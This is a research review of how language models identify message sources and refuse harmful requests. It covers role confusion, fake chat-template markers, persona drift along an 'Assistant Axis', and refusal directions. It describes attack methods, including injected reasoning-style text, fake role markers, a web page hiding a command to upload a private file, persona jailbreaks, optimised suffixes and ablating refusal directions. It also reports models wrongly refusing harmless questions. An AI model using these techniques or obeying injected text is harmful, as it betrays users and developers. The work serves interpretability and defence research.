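In principle, a model can easily work out the true source of an instruction, because chat templates mark the start of each message with a reserved token that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer could track sources using these tokens. One attention head would record which role names directly follow a message start, and a second would retrieve the latest of them, much as an induction head retrieves an earlier token. This proves that a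 transformer can solve the problem, but not that training leads to this solution.

### Probes trained on identical text

A probe trained on real conversations can't show how a model identifies the source of a text. In those conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, and text with a reasoning label sounds like reasoning, so the probe could learn the label, the style or both.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this confound by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing the same passages under each of five labels: system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool. They then trained linear probes to name the label from the activation at a single token. Since every passage appeared under all five labels, its wording gave no clue, and a probe could succeed only by detecting what the label changes inside the model. For each token,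 the probe gives a probability for every role, such as:

reasoning score = P(reasoning label | activation at the token)

They applied these probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The conversation included passages of the model's own reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average score of the reasoning passages |
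|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| User label on everything | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's text scored only 3% for reasoning and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probes worked on real dialogue. But the reasoning passages' score hardly changed when the labels were removed or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style both affect the same internal representation of a role, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict. They call the result role confusion.

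One conversation is weak evidence for this, but a larger test gave a similar result. The researchers put a tool label on user-written text from 200 real conversations and tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The text's average user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues also go too far in claiming that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations. Their probes learned to recognise labels on web text, so the labels must leave some trace in the activations. The model might even represent the true label separately, in a way these probes miss because their training data did not include text whose style conflicted with its label. Training a probe on such text could test this.

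### Role confusion and successful attacks

To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues used an attack that adds text in the style of the model's own reasoning to a user message or tool output. They then had another language model rephrase the text to remove that style but keep the argument. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%, and the text's average reasoning score in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%.

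The style itself is a more likely cause than a less convincing argument after rephrasing. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument seems to matter little.

Another experiment tested ordinary prompt injection. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it, including statements about who had written it. They measured the user score of the command alone and grouped 1,000 trials by that score. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

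The researchers varied what the page claimed about its source, so these figures are evidence about roles in general but not about style. They also don't prove that the user score causes success. The surrounding text might make a command more noticeable and so raise both the score and the success rate. The relationship did hold among pages that all attributed the command to the user, which makes this explanation less likely. A direct test would shift the activations along the probe's direction while leaving the text unchanged.

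As an outside check, Gupta and Tembey (2026), two researchers at a security company, compared internal signals of prompt injection in a Qwen model and a Gemma model in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model, and adapted the role probes to measure how much untrusted text resembles system text. The table gives the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where guessing would give 0.5.

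| Signal | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System score of the untrusted text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Both signals detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as the role account predicts, but the difference was clearer for attention. In Gemma, the system score barely distinguished successful from failed attacks. Even that small difference may be partly due to how the researchers strengthened 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks. They added text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, which could itself raise the system score. Role confusion may therefore be only one of the ways an injection succeeds.

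### Content and structure

Edelman and colleagues agree that models confuse roles but dispute that style alone determines which role a model assigns to a text. They distinguish a message's content (its style and subject) from its structure (the markers and role names around it). An attacker can imitate both. A fake marker looks like a real one to a person, but software normally splits it into several ordinary tokens.

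To separate the two cues, content and structure, researchers gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In the misleading-content test, they joined the text of several real messages into one, so part of it sounded like a different speaker. In the fake-structure test, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and inserted fake markers.

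Models differed in how much they relied on content and structure. Misleading content hardly ever caused errors in Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with fake structure.

The exact proportions are uncertain. Edelman and colleagues report that the results appear to depend on the question's wording. For each model, they also tried several kinds of fake marker and kept the most effective one, which makes structure look more influential. Since the answers come from the models' output, they don't show how a model represents roles internally. Still, the differences between models are hard to explain by style alone.

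*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of structure more precisely. Some serving software converts a fake marker in a tool output into the genuine reserved token. The researchers used this to compare injections with identical characters, whose markers reached the model either as reserved tokens or as ordinary ones. A control kept the total number of tokens equal.

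With ordinary tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. The text was identical, so its style can't explain the difference. In Qwen3-8B, success fell by only 8 points, but the gap grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed the model's written reasoning. This model seems able to recognise a fake marker's text by reasoning about it.

Zhan and colleagues also found that instruction tuning strengthened the preference for reserved markers in every pair of base and tuned models they tested. Tuning therefore teaches models to use the genuine boundary, but not exclusively.

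Fake markers can work well even as ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues tested six recent commercial models on the office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Models refuse some harmful tasks whoever asks, so the researchers divided how often a model carried out a task from a tool output by how often it did so when the user asked. The ratio ranged from 63% to 104%. Their setup let attackers insert text that the benchmark's default format would have altered. With the default format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5.

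### Why resistance to one cue leaves the other open

Several rules for identifying a speaker give the right answer on ordinary conversations and differ only under attack. Edelman and colleagues describe three of them:

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Fake structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust any marker, real or fake | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
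| Trust only reserved markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Training on ordinary conversations does not favor the last rule. To see which rules models learn, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which word frequencies differed between users and tools, and the assistant replied differently to each. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens. Instruction tuning then introduced reserved markers, and a final stage added messages with misleading content, paired with correct replies.

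After instruction tuning, the models handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake structure, but misleading content caused errors. After the final training stage, they resisted misleading content but made errors when given fake structure. Attacks that combined both cues remained effective throughout.

Neither tuning stage contained fake markers, so treating every marker as real worked as well as treating only reserved ones as real. Pretraining had also already included markers made of ordinary tokens. The attention patterns fit this explanation. Before the final stage, the two-layer models attended mainly to nearby content. Afterwards, they attended mainly to the latest role name, whether it followed a real marker or a fake one.

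A similar experiment with Qwen3.5-27B used the snippet question. The researchers trained one copy against misleading content and another against fake structure, then tested both on attacks left out of training. The table shows how often each model named the right source.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
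| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Resistance generalized well to new attacks of the same kind but hardly at all to attacks of the other kind. Unlike the small transformers, the original Qwen model was vulnerable to both cues from the start, so training against content failed to remove its weakness to structure but did not create it.

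### A detector trained on random text

The software that runs a model tracks the true source of every message. If a probe can read which source the model assigns to the text, any mismatch is a warning. Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea. They trained probes to distinguish tool outputs from other messages, using artificial conversations filled with random tokens. At test time, they flagged a tool output if the probe classified any token in it as part of a user or assistant message. Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for one of its own models.

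In Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks without flagging any of the harmless examples. It outperformed both probes trained on real injections and probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. The test included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, so it measured how well the detector finds dangerous injections, not all injections.

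Random tokens have no style, so probes trained on them could learn only the effects of structure. Yet the probes detected some attacks that relied purely on content. This supports the claim by Ye and colleagues that different cues contribute to a shared representation of roles, but they seem to be wrong that style always determines what that representation contains.

### Identifying the source and obeying it

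A model that identifies every source correctly could still follow the wrong one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other from the user. Every model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

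They also put both instructions in the user's message to measure what the system role adds. Moving an instruction to the system message raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered compliance by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token before the reply predicted with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each message and which instruction was in the system message reached 80%, so the activations contained additional information. Edelman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models encode the source of instructions. But the probe learned to predict which instruction would win, and a model could represent that without representing who gave each instruction.

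Steering gave better evidence of a causal effect. On four of the conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions at layer 12 raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, not counting broken replies. With the direction that best separated the outcomes, compliance reached only 16%.

The steering may not have acted on authority alone. Each conflict had two versions, with the system and user instructions swapped. A vector that makes the model favour the system message should work in both versions, whereas one that makes it favour a particular output, such as plain prose, would work only when the system message contains the instruction for it. Steering worked in both versions for two of the four conflicts, which is closer to what a signal of authority should do, but in only one version for the other two.

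Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the cues by changing how an instruction reached a model while keeping its wording fixed. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time. In separate messages, its share fell to between 23% and 63%. (These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction.)

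The models differed in how much weight they gave the developer's instruction. When it came first and conflicted with a later message, Qwen 3 models followed it only 6% to 17% of the time, since they mostly followed whichever message came later. The two gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank developer messages above user messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time.

gpt-oss-20b is also the model in which Ye and colleagues found that labels made almost no difference to the score of reasoning-style text. Laddha and colleagues found that roles do affect its behaviour. When a developer's instruction came last, both gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time from the real developer role, compared with 54% to 63% when the same text appeared in a user message with a written label. Short, plain instructions don't sound much like any particular speaker, so the role may have more influence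 there than it does against a strong contrary style.

Putting a developer instruction in its real role does not always make models more likely to follow it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed an early developer instruction less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message. The templates also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the instruction changed its position relative to them. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether the models misidentified the source or gave it little weight.

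### The character that the model plays

Role labels distinguish the assistant from the user, but they don't fix what sort of character the assistant is. A user can ask the model to answer as a pirate or a criminal without hiding who is speaking. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

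Researchers asked three models to play 275 characters, including a lawyer, a ghost and a swarm, and to answer the same 240 questions as each one. They used another model to discard replies that were out of character, then averaged the activations over each character's remaining replies to get a vector for that character. In all three models, these vectors differed mainly along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. Each model's default replies lay close to the professional end.

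The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

axis = mean(default Assistant replies) − mean(vectors of fully played characters)

Pushing activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to adopt a character's identity as their own. Asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Part of the axis seems to exist before instruction tuning, since pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals.

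Lu and colleagues next tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of AI consciousness.

The latest user message predicted a model's position well (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (10%). Much of the drift may therefore be the model reacting to each message as the conversation becomes more intense, rather than sliding gradually. In one test, Qwen answered harmful requests after a persona jailbreak. Ordinary practical questions then brought it back towards the Assistant end, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

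Distance from the Assistant end of the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how readily a model takes on other characters better than it measures harmfulness.

### Limiting drift

To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If d is the direction of the axis, with length 1, and m is the minimum, the activation x becomes:

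x′ = x − min(x · d − m, 0) d

With a minimum of 5.0, the method raises a score of 3.0 to 5.0 and leaves a score of 6.0 unchanged. The researchers applied it at every token in 8 middle-to-late layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They set the minimum close to the average score of default Assistant replies.

The test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same requests were sent alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because the researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same measures.

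This is causal evidence that the model's character contributes to persona jailbreaks, but persona framing may also affect refusal more directly. In a related test, steering models towards the Assistant end mostly made them redirect to a harmless answer, and refusals increased only slightly in some models. Capping also failed to prevent a large minority of the harmful replies. Either the axis captures only part of the character, or these jailbreaks also work in some other way.

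### Which jailbreaks a role account covers

A model's mistakes about who wrote a text can explain attacks that imitate a more trusted source, such as a tool output that passes for a user message or a user message that passes for the model's own reasoning. A change in the model's character can explain part of why persona framing works. No experiment has established that these are the same mechanism. The role probes measure who seems to have written a text, while the Assistant Axis measures what kind of character is replying.

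Neither account easily explains the other main types of jailbreak. A person who rewrites a harmful request in innocent terms, puts it in code or adds an optimised suffix is still a real user writing a user message, so a model could identify the source of every token correctly and still answer. Ye and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that imitate a trusted role, and leave open whether other kinds of attack also involve role confusion. Applying role probes to optimised suffixes would be a simple way to check.

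Mistaking one source for another can't fully explain why a model gives a harmful answer. Models usually refuse harmful requests that really come from the user and carry the user's full authority, so text needs more than being mistaken for the user's to get past a refusal. It can get past one if the model mistakes it for its own reasoning, perhaps because it then appears to show that the model has already decided to comply.

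## The view that jailbreaks suppress a refusal signal

Researchers first explained jailbreaks by how developers train models, without examining the models' internals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes. One is competing objectives, where a prompt can bring a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests. For example, an attacker may add an instruction to begin the reply with an agreeing phrase. That instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions.

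The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a harmful request written in a code or an unusual language without having learned to refuse it in that form. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes these two causes as a prominent hypothesis, and says researchers don't know enough about why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

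Both causes concern training, so they don't explain what changes in a model's activations when an attack succeeds. One proposal is that refusing depends on an internal signal, which jailbreaks weaken until the model answers.

### A direction that controls refusal

The best-known evidence for such a signal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions by taking the difference in means at each layer and each template token after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate direction that had the most effect on refusals and the least on other behaviour.

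They then tested this refusal direction by ablating it and by adding it. The models normally refused 100 harmful requests almost every time, but ablating the direction made refusals much rarer and unsafe replies common. On 100 harmless requests, adding the direction made the models refuse. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with the direction added, it replied that such information could be dangerous. The models' refusals therefore depend on this direction, and adding it is enough to cause a refusal.

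Ablation also left most other abilities intact. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on a test of general knowledge, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on school maths problems. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which has questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, perhaps because these topics are close to ones that models refuse to discuss. Anyone who can edit an open model's weights can therefore disable most of its refusals.

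The Llama-2 models are a partial exception. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system message, but to only 22.6% with its default system message, which contains safety guidelines. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system message made little difference to the Qwen models. Llama-2 can apparently still decline harmful requests without this direction, at least when its system message contains safety guidelines.

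Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues later studied this question by comparing the last instruction token with the last template token.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector so that adding it caused refusals, and ablating it prevented them while changing replies to harmless requests as little as possible. Ablating the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores less than ablating the difference in means did, and, more importantly, the method found many such directions.

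In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the researchers found whole regions of activation space in which the directions they sampled controlled refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of all the vectors of this form:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The definition excludes negative values of λ because they could push against refusal. Every model had cones with up to five dimensions, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in the largest Qwen model compared and 1,536 in the smallest.

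A cone doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Directions at right angles look separate, because ablating one of them leaves the score along the other unchanged:

if r · v = 0, then (x − (x · v) v) · r = x · r

But this is only true at the point where the researcher edits the activation. Later layers compute new values from the edited activation, so ablating v can still change the score along r, even though the two directions are at right angles. Take an activation with three entries, (3, 2, 10), where the first is the score along v, the second is the score along r, and the third stands for everything else. Suppose the next layer adds the first entry to the second. Normally the result is (3, 5, 10), so the score along r is 5. If a researcher ablates v first, the activation becomes (0, 2, 10), the layer adds 0, and the score along r is only 2.

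Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with real refusal directions: ablating either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer under study, and the reverse also holds:

cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating v, r), and cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating r, v)

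Cosine similarity is the score along a direction divided by the length of the activation. In the example it falls from 0.43 to 0.20, so v and r are not independent.

Even by this standard, the researchers found several directions that reduced refusals when ablated, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one direction.

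Finding several refusal directions is weaker evidence against a bottleneck. If each direction could fully replace the others, ablating one would not stop any refusals. It does stop some, so the directions probably combine at a later step, perhaps by adding up until they pass a threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised every direction towards the same example replies, which they had generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

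### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Refusals for safety or policy reasons formed one group, and refusals of impossible or unclear requests formed another.

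Yet whichever direction the researchers steered along, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 92% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. A direction computed from questions about the model's body or feelings produced replies stressing that the model was not human, while one computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions adjust a single shared control.

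That conclusion goes a little too far, because we can't learn much about how the directions differ from a push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything. In addition, the direction from incomplete requests had no clear effect in Qwen. The refusal rates were 50% and 47%, and the researchers had chosen the test prompts so that both rates would be 50% without steering.

Ablating a direction derived from one kind of refusal usually removed only a minority of refusals in a pooled test, whereas ablating a direction derived from all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%. This suggests that the kinds share a component that an average over one kind captures poorly. The results for ordinary safety refusals are hard to reconcile. The paper's text reports that ablating their direction nearly eliminated such refusals, but ablating it removed only 2% to 14% of refusals in the pooled test. The pool also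 contained other kinds of refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The common component might consist of a small core of features that Joad and colleagues, using sparse autoencoders, found active across all 11 kinds of refusal. They also found many more features that went with a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly breaks the refusal direction down into features for hedging, politeness, official-sounding language, apology and the first person. Only one of these features produces the opening word of the refusal, and the causal effect comes through that word. Much of a refusal direction can therefore relate to the tone of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

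### What produces the signal

The refusal direction alone doesn't explain how a harmful request leads to a refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced part of that process in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for features close to the refusal direction that affected the first word of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers treated these as refusal features and those specific to some categories as harm features.

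The researchers then suppressed the harm features, and activity in the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features, from a set 100 times larger, reduced it by only 5% and 19%. In normal operation, then, features that respond to a harmful subject such as violence or drugs help to switch on more general refusal features. These make the model more likely to start its reply with "I", as in "I cannot".

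The feature labels are less certain than the causal link. Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how widely they appeared across categories, not by what they respond to, so some "harm" features may act on refusal directly, as the paper suggests for Gemma.

Attention heads carry some of this information to the position where the model forms its reply. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, worked backwards from the refusal direction to find the heads that supply it in two Llama models. Once a head has settled where to attend, it only multiplies its input x by matrices. For a matrix W, this identity holds:

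(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector Wᵀr is the direction in the input that the head converts into a signal along r. Repeating the calculation layer by layer shows which earlier heads could contribute. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward layers and the rescaling between layers, so it gives only part of the circuit.

The circuit also contains backup features, which evidently switch on when others are removed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for small sets of features whose removal would turn a refusal into an answer. Many features in these sets, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed all the features, Gemma answered about a third of 861 harmful requests and Llama about 70%. When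 they removed only the active ones, Gemma answered 12% and Llama 43%.

### How narrow the bottleneck is

Backup features can support the idea of a bottleneck, although they might seem to contradict it. Prakash and colleagues began with features that point nearly along the refusal direction, so the backups mostly write along that direction too. If individual features are removed, others can take over, whereas ablating the direction cancels what all of them write along it. This would explain how a behaviour with thousands of contributing features can depend so heavily on one direction.

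Work on other languages also supports this view. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased harmful answers in the other languages too. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, and the models then answered around 90% or more of harmful requests in languages where they normally refuse. Refusals in different languages begin with different words, so the direction can't merely encode an English phrase.

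Refusal directions don't always transfer well between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that have little training data. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The English direction worked well in Belarusian, but directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much less effective. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, although ablating the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

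Weak refusal directions are unsurprising in languages where the model rarely refuses, because the prompts produce little refusal signal to measure. Adding the English direction is a more informative test. It cut harmful answers from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the later layers can respond to a refusal signal in these languages, even though harmful requests seldom produce one.

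Together, the experiments are strong evidence that refusals of harmful requests depend on a narrow part of the model's activation space, probably a small set of related directions rather than a single one. But the Llama-2 results show that some refusals can occur without it.

### The signal during a jailbreak

Ablation shows that removing the refusal signal can prevent a refusal, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks work this way. A jailbreak could instead keep the model from recognizing a request as harmful, so that the signal never arises. Yin and colleagues found that suppressing a few early attention heads was enough to stop refusals, but they note that real attacks may also use other pathways.

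Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B while one optimised suffix was jailbreaking it. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused, each one alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests. With this suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction also contributed much less, and they attended to the suffix more than to the request.

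The random suffixes are a good control because they rule out that any added text weakens the signal, but the analysis covers only one suffix and one small model. Wollschläger and colleagues later optimised suffixes specifically to weaken one of their independent directions, and these suffixes got harmful answers 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can weaken that direction, but not that attackers' suffixes normally do.

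Yeo and colleagues tested prompts that rewrite harmful requests to look harmless. They had another model turn each prompt back into an openly harmful request, and kept the cases where the model under study refused the open version. Compared with the open versions, activity in the refusal features was lower by these amounts:

| Model | Rewriting succeeded | Rewriting failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 18% |
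| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% |

In both models the drop was about four times as large when the attack succeeded, as the suppression account predicts. The comparison covers a minority of the successful attacks, since the models refused only 38% to 42% of the open versions. Suffixes built from readable words also reduced the refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

A drop in the signal could still be a by-product of whatever made the model answer. A better test would keep the attack in the prompt, restore the signal to its level for the same request without the attack, and check whether the refusal returns. The size of the increase matters because a large enough one makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga. Arditi and colleagues' suffix analysis and Yeo and colleagues' comparison measured the signal without restoring it.

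"Suppression" is also a poor description of some attacks. When a user translates a request into Bashkir, for example, the refusal signal may never form. Ivanova measured how well the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, on a scale where 1 means two distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Mismatched generalisation would look like this inside a model, with a refusal mechanism that exists but isn't activated by an unfamiliar form of request. A weak refusal signal could therefore mean either that the model failed to detect the harm, or that it detected the harm but the attack blocked the step to refusal.

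## The view that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

To test whether a jailbroken model still recognises that a request is harmful, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on refusal. The standard refusal direction mixes harm with refusal, because researchers usually compute it from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse. For example, Llama-3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy. An activation that reflects harm should be similar for this question and other harmless requests, while one that reflects refusal should be closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model refuses.

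### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal after it

At each layer of three chat models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B), Zhao and colleagues computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless requests. They then gave the activation x for each mistake a score:

score = cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)

A positive score means that x is closer to the harmful average. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the models answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that they refused were mostly closer to the harmless average. Both results reversed at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models represent harm mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly after it.

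Some of this pattern could come from the choice of requests. The refused harmless requests all came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, which also supplied some of the questions in the harmless average. Similar phrasing could have put the refused requests close to that average, regardless of harm. Phrasing may also matter more at the end of the instruction, where the token varies between requests, than at the end of the template, where it is always the same.

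Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed this direction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the scores along the direction, so the direction could partly measure something as trivial as whether a request ends in a question mark. But after the researchers corrected for the last token, the scores still agreed well between models trained on the same recipe, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes. The direction therefore also measures something else, though not necessarily harm.

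The harmfulness and refusal directions have a low cosine similarity, about 0.1 in Llama-2. This is weak evidence that they are separate, partly because they come from different token positions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) first treated a similarly low value as evidence of separate features, then withdrew that interpretation because the value came largely from the model wrongly refusing harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

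### A test that separates the two directions

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Counting refusals therefore doesn't show what each direction represents.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes a request seem more harmful to the model should produce "Certainly", while one that only makes the model decline should produce "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2.

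| Request | Direction of the push | Usual answer | Main effect of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | No | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | Stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Certainly | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Stays "Certainly" |

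The third row is good evidence that the refusal direction does not measure harm. If it did, pushing away from refusal could not make a harmless request seem harmful. The result makes sense if the direction mainly controls whether the model agrees or declines.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction at every token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the request, it had almost no effect on the judgement, whereas the harmfulness direction changed it. This also supports a distinction between the two, but the refusal direction was computed at a template token and may simply work badly elsewhere. A full comparison would test both directions at both positions.

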